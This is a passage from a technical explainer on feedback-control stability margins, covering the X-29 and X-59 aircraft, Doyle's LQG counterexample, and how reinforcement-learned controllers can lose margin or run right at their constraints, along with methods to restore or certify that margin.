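at every frequency, so the curve never enters the disk of radius one around −1. That disk covers the real axis from −2 to 0. If the curve crosses the negative real axis at all, it does so at −2 or further out. The gain would have to fall to one half to bring the crossing to −1, and raising the gain only moves it further away. Where $L$ has a magnitude of one, the disk keeps it at least 60 degrees away from −1. More generally, the loop survives any combined change $f$ whose real part is above one half. The two limits are therefore not available together: if the gain drops to 0.7, the tolerable phase shift drops to 44 degrees.

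The controller $u=-3x$ from the previous section is the LQR controller for the plant $dx/dt=x+u$ with cost $3x^2+u^2$. Its margins are better than guaranteed, with a lower gain limit of one third and a phase margin of 71 degrees, and its sensitivity is below one at every frequency.

However, the theorem depends on all of its assumptions. The controller must act continuously and measure the whole state without delay, the model must have the right structure, and the errors must enter the plant at the same point as the control action. A controller that samples its measurements at intervals has smaller guaranteed margins. A controller that estimates the state from partial, noisy measurements has no guaranteed margins, as John Doyle proved in 1978 with a counterexample described in the next section.

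Actuator lag also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the one-equation plant has an actuator with a time constant of half a unit, so that it covers about 63% of the way to a new command in that time. With the same controller, the phase margin falls from 71 degrees to 19, and the peak of the sensitivity rises from 1 to 3.2. The controller is still optimal for the model the designer used, but that model leaves out the actuator.

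### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found that the logarithm of sensitivity obeys a conservation law. For any controller that stabilises the plant,

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_i \operatorname{Re}(p_i),$$

where the $p_i$ are the unstable poles of $L$, the rates at which the system diverges without feedback. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If the plant and controller are stable by themselves, the total is zero, and every improvement at some frequencies costs an equal deterioration at others. If the plant is unstable, the deterioration is always larger than the improvement.

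This law applies only if $L$ falls off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. In the ideal LQR loop, $L$ falls off exactly as $1/\omega$, so the sensitivity can stay at or below one at every frequency without breaking the law. That would require an actuator and sensors of unlimited speed. Every real component adds some lag, which makes $L$ fall off faster, and the law applies again. This is why the slow actuator raised the peak sensitivity from one to 3.2.

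In principle, a designer could spread the deterioration so thinly over an infinite range of frequencies that nobody would notice it. Stein explains why this fails in practice. To keep $|S|$ just above one over a wide range, the controller would have to shape $L$ precisely over that whole range, and real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency $W$, which he calls the available bandwidth. Above $W$ the designer can only make sure that $L$ is small, so $|S|$ is about one there. The whole amount $\pi p$ for an unstable pole $p$ then has to fit between 0 and $W$. The average of $\ln|S|$ over that range is $\pi p/W$, and since the peak cannot be lower than the average,

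$$M\ \ge\ e^{\pi p/W}.$$

How hard the plant is to control depends on the ratio of the available bandwidth to the speed of the unstable pole. Stein's rule of thumb is that this ratio should be at least ten. The lower bound on peak sensitivity is 1.37 at a ratio of ten and 4.8 at a ratio of two.

For the X-29, Stein took an unstable pole of 6 radians per second and an available bandwidth of 40, which gives a bound of 1.60. The aircraft also had to follow its pilot's commands, so the sensitivity had to be low at low frequencies, up to about $\Omega_1=3$ radians per second. In Stein's simplified version, $|S|$ rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1$ and then stays flat up to $W$. The peak becomes

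$$M=e^{(\pi p+\Omega_1)/W},$$

or 1.73, which he rounds to about 1.75. Such a peak guarantees a phase margin of only 33 degrees, close to the 35 that his model loop reached. Design teams had argued for years about who was doing something wrong, and Stein's complaint is that this short calculation at the start would have told them that the aircraft was marginal.

Grauer checked the calculation against detailed models of the X-29 and found the conclusion sound but some of the reasoning wrong. Stein attributed the figure of 40 to bending of the fuselage and to the computer's sampling rate. According to NASA's records, the structure began to vibrate at about 70 radians per second, and the computer was fast enough. The limiting part was an actuator with a pole at 20 radians per second. In one model, the basic loop had an effective bandwidth of about 25, the sensors and filters reduced it to 16,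 and extra compensation in the control law then raised it to 40. So $W$ depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein treated it as a property of the hardware.

The detailed models also had higher peaks than Stein's formula gives. Where the unstable pole was about 5 radians per second, the peaks reached 2.0 with the backup controller and 2.7 with the main one, and both controllers had phase margins of about 35 degrees. Grauer's work qualifies Stein's claim that no controller could have met the required phase margin of 45 degrees. A peak of 1.75 doesn't guarantee that margin, but doesn't rule it out either, as the loop with a peak of 8 shows. The better evidence for Stein's claim is that several teams looked for an acceptable controller and didn't find one.

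### Where the required values come from

The military standard that the X-29 failed to meet dates from 1975. The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced it and refers designers of new aircraft to a successor from SAE, an engineering society. A table in the 1975 standard required margins of 6 decibels and 45 degrees for most of the aircraft's motions, 4.5 decibels and 30 degrees for very slow ones, and 8 decibels and 60 degrees for structural vibration. The vibration margins were larger because models are less accurate at high frequencies. These values applied within the normal range of speeds, and beyond it the requirements fell in steps. At the aircraft's limit speed, the requirement for most motions was 4.5 decibels and 30 degrees, and at 15% above that speed the aircraft only had to be stable.

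These numbers were in the range that earlier, successful aircraft had used, and nobody had derived them from a theory. The margins had to cover errors in the model, differences between individual aircraft, wear, and maintenance mistakes. A manufacturer could propose its own margins after analysing those variations, but they could not be less than half the values in the table.

NASA used similar reasoning for the X-59, an experimental aircraft meant to fly supersonically without a loud boom. Its shape makes it unstable in pitch at low speed, and without control its deviations double in about 0.22 seconds. Brandon (2024), the project's chief engineer at NASA, says in the talk *X-59* that the preliminary design mostly met the margins of 6 decibels and 45 degrees. The margins shrank as the engineers added detail to their models of the structure, sensors, filters, actuators and delays, because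 some of the early margin had existed only while the models were incomplete.

The engineers proposed 4.5 decibels and 34 degrees instead, about three quarters of the usual values. They argued that the standard covers wear and maintenance as well as modelling error. Grauer adds that the military levels are meant for an aircraft's whole service life, which demands more than the X-59's mission. To compensate for the smaller margins, the engineers ran many simulations with randomly varied parameters and required the probability of instability to be below 5 in 100,000. They also planned to estimate the margins during each test flight and continue only while these stayed above 3 decibels and 22.5 degrees. FLYING reported that the aircraft had completed 13 flights by the spring of 2026 and reached a top speed of Mach 0.95 in the first ten.

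The X-59 is only about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure starts to vibrate at about half the frequency, so its designers had little more room than the X-29's did. Grauer applied Stein's formula with a bandwidth estimated from the hardware, and the result was too optimistic. He concludes that the formula gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set requirements, and he prefers to set them with detailed models and simulation.

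For rockets, NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* (2022) gives norms of 6 decibels of gain margin and 30 degrees of phase margin for the nominal vehicle, and 3 decibels and 20 degrees after the analyst has varied the vehicle's parameters over their expected range. The second pair is a reserve beyond the known uncertainty. A design that falls short needs more analysis, including what would happen if the instability occurred and whether another controller would lower the overall risk. NASA is willing to consider smaller margins once a vehicle has flown successfully and tests have confirmed the model.

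### Margin against uncertainty

Whether a 45-degree phase margin is enough depends on how wrong the model may be at the frequencies where the loop is active. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model used to design their controller. The model fits all the drives well up to 2 or 3 radians per second on a rescaled frequency axis. Above that, the drives differ from the model and from one another in both gain and phase. A 45-degree margin might be enough for a slow controller on these drives but would be too little for a fast one.

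A comparison at each frequency is more informative. The derivation in MIT's notes implies that a loop is safe if the relative error at every frequency satisfies

$$|\delta(j\omega)|<\left|\frac{1+L(j\omega)}{L(j\omega)}\right|.$$

For the small loop with a gain of 25, the right-hand side has a minimum of 0.49 at about 1.9 radians per second and rises to 9 at 5 radians per second. The loop can therefore tolerate a model that is wrong by a factor of several at the higher frequency, but an error of 50% near the lower one can make it unstable. An engineer who can take only a few measurements should take them near 1.9 radians per second.

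In NASA's simulations of the X-59, the probability of instability did not correlate with the gain and phase margins, a result Brandon singles out as interesting. He doesn't explain it in his slides. The simulations varied many things, including aerodynamic forces, weight, sensor errors and delays, and each of these matters more in some flight conditions than in others. This may explain the result, because a condition with a small margin and an accurate model can be safer than one with a large margin and a poor model. If so, requiring the same margins across the whole flight envelope is too strict in some conditions and too lenient in others.

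### What these margins leave out

All the formulas above use a linear model of small motions around one operating point, so they do not account for saturation. Replacing $u=-3x$ with $u=-11x$ in the one-equation plant raises the phase margin from 71 to 85 degrees and lets the gain fall to one eleventh of its original value instead of one third, but the recoverable set still ends at a deviation of 1.

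A further difficulty is that a nonlinear controller has no single $L$. An engineer can use a linear approximation near each operating point and compute margins there, but those margins hold only near that point. Suppose training produced a policy that pushes with $-3x$ up to a deviation of 0.2, and beyond that applies a constant push of 0.6, although the actuator could deliver 1. Its margins at rest are exactly those of the linear controller, so no measurement at rest would reveal that it recovers only from deviations below 0.6.

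Simulation can cover part of this gap. Seiler and colleagues show how to turn the smallest destabilising change $f$ into an ordinary dynamic component. An engineer can insert this component into a full nonlinear simulation that includes actuator limits and large disturbances. The 1975 military standard already called for analysis to include the effects of major nonlinearities, and its guidance recommended checking the response at small, medium and large control-surface movements.

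### The price of margin

In the table for the small loop, lowering the gain from 25 to 10 raises the phase margin from 29 to 77 degrees. It also raises the uncorrected share of any steady disturbance from 29% to 50%. If the engineers know the plant to within a few per cent, they don't need most of the extra margin.

Lowering the controller's gain isn't always safer for an unstable plant, because too little gain also causes loss of control. At the X-29's most unstable condition in Grauer's study, the main controller's gain could rise by 5.0 decibels or fall by 6.8 before the aircraft became unstable. The backup controller's gain could rise by 6.4 decibels or fall by 4.3. Increasing the margin for one part of the dynamics can also reduce the margin for another. Brandon notes that giving the X-59 more margin against structural vibration tends to reduce the margin for the motion of the aircraft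 as a whole.

Beyond a certain point, a designer can increase the stability margin only by changing the hardware or the plant. With Stein's figures for the X-29, a peak low enough to guarantee 45 degrees of phase margin would need an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second, twice what the aircraft had. The alternative was to reduce the unstable pole from 6 to about 2.5. But the designers had made the aircraft unstable on purpose. Stein explains that a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down against the lift of the wings, which makes the aircraft less efficient, and that the tail's weight reduces the payload. Meeting the standard by reducing the instability would have sacrificed some of the performance that the X-29 was built to demonstrate.

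## Why training for performance leaves small margins, and how to restore them

LQR guarantees its margins only when the controller measures the whole state, and most machines measure only part of it. For example, a position sensor on a robot arm doesn't measure the arm's speed, so the controller has to infer it from past measurements. Learned controllers also often have only partial measurements, and they are usually not rewarded for margin.

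### Doyle's counterexample

An LQG controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's state, with an LQR rule, which treats that estimate as the true state. The filter runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects the model's state whenever the predicted measurement differs from the actual one. If the plant is linear and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower average quadratic cost.

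Safonov and Athans proved that LQR has guaranteed margins, but it remained unclear whether any guarantee survived the addition of an estimator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQR with an estimator, known as LQG, has no guaranteed margins.

His example is an unstable plant with two states, of which the controller measures one:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

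Here $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $n$, and $v$ is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, so a designer who wants small deviations and doesn't mind hard pushes chooses a large $q$. The optimal push is $-c$ times the sum of the two estimated states, where $c=2+\sqrt{4+q}$. The estimator corrects both estimates by $k=2+\sqrt{4+n}$ times the difference between the measured and the predicted $y$.

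Now suppose that the real plant responds $m$ times as strongly to a push as the model predicts. The loop becomes unstable when $m$ rises to

$$1+\frac{1}{ck}.$$

Both $c$ and $k$ are larger than 4, so the loop can tolerate only a rise of less than 1/16 (6.25%) in the plant's gain. This margin shrinks further as $q$ and $n$ grow. When the controller measures both states, however, the gain has no upper limit and its lower limit is $2/c$, so increasing $q$ makes the loop more tolerant.

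| $q$ and $n$ | Highest tolerable gain, one state measured | Lowest tolerable gain, both states measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.056 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.030 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.0067 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.0009 | 0.06 |

The cost function penalizes the two states only through their sum, so when the plant rests at $x_1=-x_2$, only the push that holds it there is penalized. When $q$ is large, the optimal controller removes the sum quickly and lets the remaining deviation fade slowly, over about 32 units of time at $q=1{,}000$. Such slow decay is already close to instability. With the estimator in the loop, an error in the plant's gain makes the model predict the wrong response to every push. The loop multiplies that error by both $c$ and $k$, so a very small error is enough to turn slow decay into slow growth.

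Control engineers had been trying to improve loops informally by putting a small penalty on control effort and assuming a large disturbance. In Doyle's example, both reduce the margin. Doyle added that fragile examples with stable plants are easy to construct, and concluded that designers have to test the margins of every LQG controller they build.

The example is unusual in that the disturbance reaches both states equally. If it enters only where the push does, then at $q=1$ raising its intensity from one to a million increases the highest tolerable gain from 1.08 to about 6. Designers can exploit this by designing the estimator for a large disturbance at the actuator, whether or not one exists, a method called loop transfer recovery. The drawback is that the estimator then relies more on its measurements and passes more of their noise to the actuator. An LQG controller is therefore not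 always fragile, but optimality does not guarantee a safe margin.

### Policy search on the same plant

Minimising an average cost is the same as maximising an average reward, so reinforcement learning on Doyle's plant has the same fragile optimum. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether searching for the highest reward would find this optimum. They used a version of the plant measured every 0.1 seconds, with $q$ and $n$ both set to 1,000. The optimal controller for this plant tolerates only gains from 0.9802 to 1.0007 and phase shifts of up to 0.070 degrees.

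The policy was a linear controller with two memory states and four adjustable numbers. The search started from 30,000 random settings of those numbers and improved each with 100 gradient steps. The best policy had a cost 8.3% above the optimum. It tolerated gains from 0.9633 to 1.0109 and a phase shift of 0.331 degrees. Its upper gain margin of 1.1% was about fifteen times that of the optimal controller, but ordinary differences between two motors of the same type could exceed it.

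In practice, reinforcement learning estimates the reward and its gradient from a limited number of noisy trials. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated both exactly from the plant's equations, which is equivalent to running unlimited trials, so a shortage of data can't explain the small margins. Those trials would all have a plant gain of exactly one, so a policy loses no reward for being unstable at a gain of 1.02.

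The second example in the paper is a simplified flexible aircraft with a slow rigid motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped vibration at 10. The optimal controller tolerates combined gain and phase changes only inside a disk that spans gains from 0.991 to 1.009. In 25 runs, policy search found simpler controllers with costs 4% to 18% above the optimum. Some tolerated gain changes of little more than 1%, while others tolerated about 30%. Policies with similar rewards can have very different margins, so an engineer can't determine the margin from a training curve.

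### Why more noise isn't enough

On Doyle's plant, trying to toughen a policy by training it with stronger random disturbances makes the margin smaller. Stronger disturbances make the model's predictions less reliable, so the optimal estimator gives more weight to the measurements. Its gain $k$ rises, and the margin $1/(ck)$ falls.

A gust of wind has the same strength whatever the controller does. An error in the plant's gain acts like an extra push of $(m-1)u$, which grows with the controller's own action and returns to the controller through the measurements. Training in stronger wind gives the policy no experience of this second kind of error. (The case of loop transfer recovery is an exception, because noise at the actuator leads to a design that tolerates gain errors as well.)

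Venkataraman and Seiler therefore varied the gain during training. They multiplied the controller's push by $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ was a random number between $-b$ and $b$, and tried values of $b$ up to 0.4. A policy that becomes unstable at a gain of 1.05 now does badly in some trials, so the search moves away from it. On both plants, increasing $b$ enlarged the disk margin but worsened performance. The method needs no model and also works on a physical machine, since software can scale each command before it reaches the motor. However, the evidence is numerical, and they left the theory to future work.

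A designer could also change the reward. On Doyle's plant, lowering the penalty on deviations restores some margin, but in a more complicated machine it is hard to predict which change to the reward would do so.

### How much data a fragile plant requires

A controller with a tiny margin also needs a very accurate model, and an accurate model takes a lot of data. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, put a lower limit on how much. In their setting, an engineer runs $N$ separate experiments on a linear plant with unknown parameters, and an algorithm of any kind turns the records into a fixed linear controller. The excess cost is the average cost of that controller minus the cost of the best one. They prove that

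$$\text{excess cost}\ \ge\ \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(HF^{-1})}{4N}.$$

$H$, the Hessian, measures how steeply the cost rises when the parameters used to design the controller are slightly wrong. $F$, the Fisher information, measures how much one experiment reveals about those parameters. Multiplying $H$ by the inverse of $F$ weights the uncertainty about the parameters by how sensitive the cost is to errors in them. The trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, adds up the result over all the parameters.

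With a single unknown parameter, the proven lower bound on the excess is $H/(4NF)$. After many experiments, the best possible estimate of the parameter has a variance of about $1/(NF)$. An error of size $e$ in the estimate produces an excess of about $\tfrac12He^2$, so the average excess is about $H/(2NF)$, twice the lower bound. An engineer reaches this average by estimating the parameter and then designing the controller as if the estimate were exact, a method called certainty equivalence.

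The theorem describes the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the given plant, because an algorithm that ignored its data could be right about one plant by luck. It applies only if $N$ is large enough and the experiments give some information about every parameter.

Lee and colleagues then apply the bound to a discrete-time plant modelled on Doyle's, in which the unknown parameter is the strength of the actuator. A number $\sigma$ sets both the penalty on control effort and the amount of measurement noise. As $\sigma$ falls towards zero, $H$ grows as $2048\,\sigma^{-3/2}$, while the information from each experiment and the cost of the optimal controller both approach constants. Reducing $\sigma$ by a factor of 100 therefore multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by about 1,000. A better sensor makes learning harder here because accurate measurements and a small penalty on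 effort lead to an aggressive design in which one deviation shrinks by only a fraction $\sqrt{\sigma}$ per time step, or 1% at $\sigma=0.0001$.

Two variants show which features of the example matter. In one, the plant is stable without a controller, and in the other, the controller measures the full state.

| Plant | Growth of $H$ | $H$ at $\sigma=0.01$ | $H$ at $\sigma=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
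| Unstable, one measurement | $2048\,\sigma^{-3/2}$ | 2 million | 2 billion |
| Stable, one measurement | $2.53\,\sigma^{-3/2}$ | 2,500 | 2.5 million |
| Unstable, full state measured | $9\,\sigma^{-1/2}$ | 90 | 900 |

The stable plant becomes fragile at the same rate as the unstable one, though it starts out much less fragile. Measuring the full state helps greatly but doesn't remove the problem, because LQR's guarantee covers only controllers that act continuously. In this discrete-time example the gain margin is less than $2\sqrt{\sigma}$, so at $\sigma=0.0001$ a 2% stronger actuator makes the loop unstable.

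The other examples in the paper concern what the sensor can measure. One is a plant that first moves in the wrong direction after a command. As a parameter $\xi$ shrinks, the measurements reveal less about the plant's state. The best achievable cost grows as $\xi^{-3}$, but the cost of learning grows as $\xi^{-4}$ and eventually dominates. In another, a change in the sensor makes the design more sensitive and the experiments less informative. Doubling the sensor parameter then requires about eight times as much data. Adding random pushes during the experiments yields more information but doesn't change this rate. Lee and colleagues argue that engineers should consider learning as well as control when they choose sensors.

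More data doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. In the misspecified example, the learner estimates one part of the actuator's effect correctly but assumes a value for the other part that is off by $\varepsilon$. The excess cost then settles at a level proportional to $\varepsilon^2H$, however many experiments the engineer runs. On a fragile plant, $H$ is so large that even a small $\varepsilon$ leads to a large excess cost.

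A learning algorithm can also be robust to errors made during learning, but this has little to do with the margin of the controller it produces. Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study policy iteration, which alternately evaluates a controller and improves it. They prove that on an LQR problem, policy iteration still ends close to the optimal controller when each evaluation has small errors. But if the optimal controller has a gain margin of only 2%, an algorithm that reliably finds it will produce a controller with that same small margin.

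### From linear theory to deep networks

Lee and colleagues' bound applies to linear plants, quadratic costs and fixed linear controllers, and it limits average cost, not margin. A deep network on a nonlinear machine meets none of these conditions exactly, but being nonlinear doesn't protect it from fragility. On Doyle's plant, the best controller of any kind is the fragile linear one, and a network could match its performance only by behaving much like it. Lee and colleagues also point out that feeding a policy a window of past measurements, as is common in reinforcement learning, doesn't avoid the difficulty.

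But these examples don't show how common fragile plants are. Lee and colleagues describe their Doyle-like plant as contrived, although they expect similar sensitivity in any system that responds strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Practical training also stops short of the optimum, and in the flexible-aircraft experiment, controllers short of the optimum had a wide range of margins. The theory establishes that training for performance can leave almost no margin, but engineers have to measure how much a particular network has left.

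### Training on varied and hostile plants

Venkataraman and Seiler's random gain is a simple case of domain randomisation. In domain randomisation, the designer chooses which properties of the plant to vary and a range for each, and training searches for the policy with the highest average reward over those ranges.

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) give some theoretical support for this practice in the LQR setting. If the designer chooses a suitable range of plants, the excess cost falls with more data at the best possible rate, as it does with certainty equivalence. With little data, robust control did better. A robust controller is designed for every plant that the data leave possible, including the worst, so it can stabilise the real plant when the estimates are still rough, though it may perform worse than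 necessary.

This guarantee covers average cost on a linear plant with the full state measured, but not any particular margin. As the excess cost falls to zero, the learned controller approaches the optimal one, so it will eventually lack whatever margin the optimal controller lacks. A designer who wants to keep a margin has to keep the range of plants wide even after the data would justify narrowing it, and accept the loss in performance.

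Averaging can also hide rare failures. Suppose one policy scores 90 on every plant in the range, and another scores 95 on 99 plants out of 100 but drops the stick on the last and scores 0. The second has the higher average, 94.05, so training will select it. The method also doesn't protect against changes in anything the designer didn't vary. A policy trained on many masses with one fixed delay may have no tolerance for a longer delay.

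Adversarial training replaces random variation with an opponent, a second policy that pushes on the plant and earns reward when the controller does badly. The two policies train in turns. Unlike random wind, an opponent that sees the controller's action $u$ can imitate a model error. A plant with 5% too much gain behaves like the nominal plant with an extra push of $0.05u$, and an opponent with a maximum push of 0.1 can supply that as long as $u$ is no larger than 2. Training against such an opponent can therefore increase the margin in principle, but it offers no guarantee by itself, because a weak opponent may never find the most damaging push. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, raise the practical objection that the designer sets the balance between performance and robustness only indirectly, through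 the opponent's maximum push, and has to train a new controller whenever the requirement changes. The same objection applies to training with random gains.

### Measuring the margin during training

Turchetta and colleagues made margin an objective alongside reward. They tuned a controller with four adjustable numbers for a small Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. For each candidate controller, they first measured the reward. They then multiplied its commands by a factor, or delayed its measurements, and checked whether the pendulum stayed up. A binary search over these factors or delays found the edge of stability in a few tests.

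A statistical model predicted the reward and margin of untested controllers, and the program then tested the one most likely to improve on the trade-offs already found. This method, called Bayesian optimisation, is used when experiments are impractical to run in large numbers. The search returned a range of controllers, from high reward with little margin to low reward with a large margin, and the engineer chose one.

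They trained five controllers with each method in simulation, for 200 rounds each, then ran every controller five times on the real pendulum in each of four conditions. The table shows the share of runs in which the pendulum fell.

| Condition | Trained for reward only | Reward and delay margin | Reward and gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified pendulum | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise added to the motor | 80% | 20% | 0% |
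| Noise added to the sensors | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Two grams added | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The controllers with a gain margin also earned the highest average reward on the real pendulum in every condition. Adding margin to a controller lowers its performance on the plant it was optimal for, but the real pendulum differed from the simulated one. The delay margin helped less, perhaps because its measurements were noisier.

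None of this is formally guaranteed. Each training test lasted five seconds, and some controllers that passed were unstable in longer simulations. The method also suits a controller with a few adjustable numbers better than a network with thousands, because the statistical model has to learn how reward and margin depend on all of them.

### Certified margins for neural controllers

In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) prove a stability margin instead of measuring it. They write the network as a linear system connected to a set of simple nonlinear units. Each unit's output lies between zero and its input, whatever the network has learned. They describe the plant's uncertainty with a similar bound, whose size is the disk margin $\alpha$. A computer then looks for an energy-like function of the plant's and controller's states that decreases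 for every combination the bounds allow. If it finds one, the loop is stable for every plant inside the disk.

Training alternates between two steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning step changes the network to raise the reward. The program then checks whether it can still prove the required margin. If it can't, it replaces the network with a nearby one that provably has the margin. This replacement is called a projection.

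The test case was a simulated cart with a flexible rod. The required disk margin was 0.353, which guarantees at least 3 decibels of gain margin and 20 degrees of phase margin, about half the usual military values. The maximum reward was 4,000. Averaged over three training runs of each controller, two networks without a margin requirement reached about 3,000, the certified network about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same certificate about 1,500. Certification therefore reduced the reward by about a quarter, but the certified network still earned about 50% more than the linear controller.

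The proof is for a simpler plant than the one in the simulation. It treats the rod as rigid, so it covers the flexible rod only if bending changes the plant's response by no more than the disk allows. It also assumes that the cart can deliver any force the controller commands, but the simulation capped the force at 20 newtons. If the network commands 40 newtons and gets 20, the effective gain is 0.5, which is outside the certified range of 0.70 to 1.43. Junnarkar and colleagues compare the networks' rewards but not their actual margins, so the experiment shows how much requiring a certificate lowers the reward, but not how fragile the other two networks were.

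An alternative is to train the network first and then verify the region from which it recovers. Junnarkar and colleagues mention several methods that do this with similar bounds on the network's units. A program searches for an energy-like function that always decreases as the system moves within some boundary. Any motion that starts inside the boundary then stays inside and ends at the resting point.

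Such a check would have shown that the previous section's nonlinear policy recovers only from deviations below 0.6, a limit that its margins at rest did not reveal. If the energy is the square of the deviation, it decreases for every deviation below 0.6 and grows above that. A steady disturbance of 0.1 lowers the upper end of the range where the energy decreases to 0.5, so the result also depends on which disturbances the engineer includes.

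For this plant, the verified region is exact. In general, these methods find a region that is certainly safe but may be much smaller than the true safe region. The region is also specific to one policy, so it can be smaller than the recoverable set. Verification leaves the network unchanged, so it doesn't reduce performance, but it also can't enlarge a safe region that is too small.

### Does successful transfer prove that there is margin?

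Deep policies trained in simulation often work on real machines, and domain randomisation has a good record in robotics. A real robot always differs from its simulated version, so if a policy works on both, the loop has tolerated that difference and must have some margin. But the engineer usually doesn't know how large the difference was or how much more the loop could have tolerated.

Turchetta and colleagues also trained two controllers directly on the pendulum, one for reward alone and one for reward and gain margin. With five extra grams on the pendulum, both kept it up in all five runs. With nine extra grams, the controller trained for reward alone let it fall every time, while the one trained for both still kept it up in every run. The success rate at five grams therefore didn't show which controller would fail at nine. The comparison covers only one controller of each kind, and when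 noise was added at five grams, both kept the pendulum up but the one trained for reward alone performed better.

Success rates therefore give a lower bound on what a policy tolerates, but they don't measure its margin. There is less evidence on margins than on transfer. Turchetta and colleagues measured margins on hardware, but only for a linear controller with four parameters. Junnarkar and colleagues certified margins for a neural network, but only in simulation.

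Engineers could measure the margins of deep policies with the same tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Jansen, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, assesses a deep policy for a Cessna Citation against criteria that engineers use for conventional flight controllers. It describes how to find the gain margin by adding a gain to the loop, and the phase margin by adding a delay. A binary search needs about four settings to place a margin among sixteen candidate values. Some of those tests end in loss of control, which does little harm to a desktop pendulum but rules out the procedure on an aircraft in flight.

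## Keeping a learned controller back from its constraints

Training for reward can use up a controller's stability margin. It also tends to make the controller operate right at its written limits, such as a maximum temperature or a top speed.

### Why the optimum lies on the limit

Suppose a machine earns more reward the higher it sets some quantity $x$, and $x$ must not exceed 1. An optimiser then keeps increasing $x$ until it reaches the limit. If the reward peaks at 0.7 instead, the optimiser stops there and the limit has no effect.

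Keeping a distance also reduces the reward more in the first case. If the reward is $x$, staying 0.05 below the limit lowers it by 0.05. If the reward is $1-(x-0.7)^2$, moving 0.05 away from the peak lowers it by only 0.0025.

Both cases occur in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026). In one task, a robot earns reward by moving quickly round a circle that lies partly outside the area it may use. One policy, trained without regard to the boundary, spent a whole episode (one complete trial) circling outside it. In two other tasks, at the easiest difficulty level, a policy trained without regard to the limits stayed within them anyway.

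Keeping a controller well below a speed limit usually lowers its reward, because moving faster is rewarded. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the correlation between reward and violation rate for seven ways of training a simulated robot. The correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 for the speed limit and from −0.27 to 0.22 for the limit on body tilt. Such a robot would probably lose little reward by learning to tilt less, but a lot by learning to slow down.

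### How large a back-off has to be

A real machine's output varies around its target. Suppose that at each time step the output differs from the target by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, independent of all earlier errors. If the limit is 1, a controller that aims at the limit exceeds it half the time. The usual remedy is a back-off, which *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) describes as the distance from the expected state to the constraint boundary. Engineers also call this constraint tightening, because the controller works to a stricter limit than the real one.

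| Back-off | Steps over the limit | Runs of 1,000 steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% | nearly 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.13% | 74% |
| 0.194 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

With a back-off of 0.15, or three standard deviations, a short test would probably find no violation. But the probability of at least one violation in a run of 1,000 steps is $1-(1-0.00135)^{1000}$, or about 0.74. Reducing that risk to 5% requires a back-off of about 3.9 standard deviations. If the reward is $x$, the larger back-off reduces it by only another 0.044.

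These figures depend heavily on the two assumptions about the error. If the error stays the same throughout a run, as with a badly calibrated sensor, a back-off of 0.15 fails in 0.13% of runs instead of 74%. If large errors are more common than the normal distribution predicts, the risk is much higher. For example, Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, raises the risk at a back-off of 0.194 from 5% of runs to about 87%.

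*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) applies back-offs to reinforcement learning for chemical processes. The method searches for the smallest back-off that keeps the process within its limits with a stated probability, because a larger one reduces performance.

A policy can also learn a back-off by itself if violations reduce its reward. Suppose that each step earns $x$ and each violation subtracts 10. The best target is then 0.852, a back-off of 0.148, and the machine exceeds its limit in about 0.15% of steps. However, that back-off fits the errors in training. If their standard deviation doubles to 0.1 in service, the same policy exceeds the limit in about 7% of steps. The policy did not learn a larger back-off because that would have lowered its reward in training.

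### Budgets that hold only on average

Constrained reinforcement learning treats safety separately from reward. Each unsafe event adds to a cost, and the designer sets a budget $d$ for the cost of an episode. Training then seeks the policy with

$$\text{the highest } J_R \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C\le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward per episode and $J_C$ the average cost. A common method is to maximise $J_R-\lambda(J_C-d)$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for cost. After each batch of episodes, the program raises $\lambda$ if the average cost was above the budget and lowers it if the cost was below. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm, works this way.

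If more reward requires more risk, the best policy uses the whole budget, for the same reason that $x$ rose to 1. But the constraint limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. With a budget of 25, a policy meets the constraint exactly if 96% of its episodes have a cost of 26 and the rest have a cost of 1. It also does so if a quarter of its episodes have a cost of 100, four times the budget, and the rest have a cost of zero. A quarter is the largest share that can have a cost of 100, since any more would push the average above 25.

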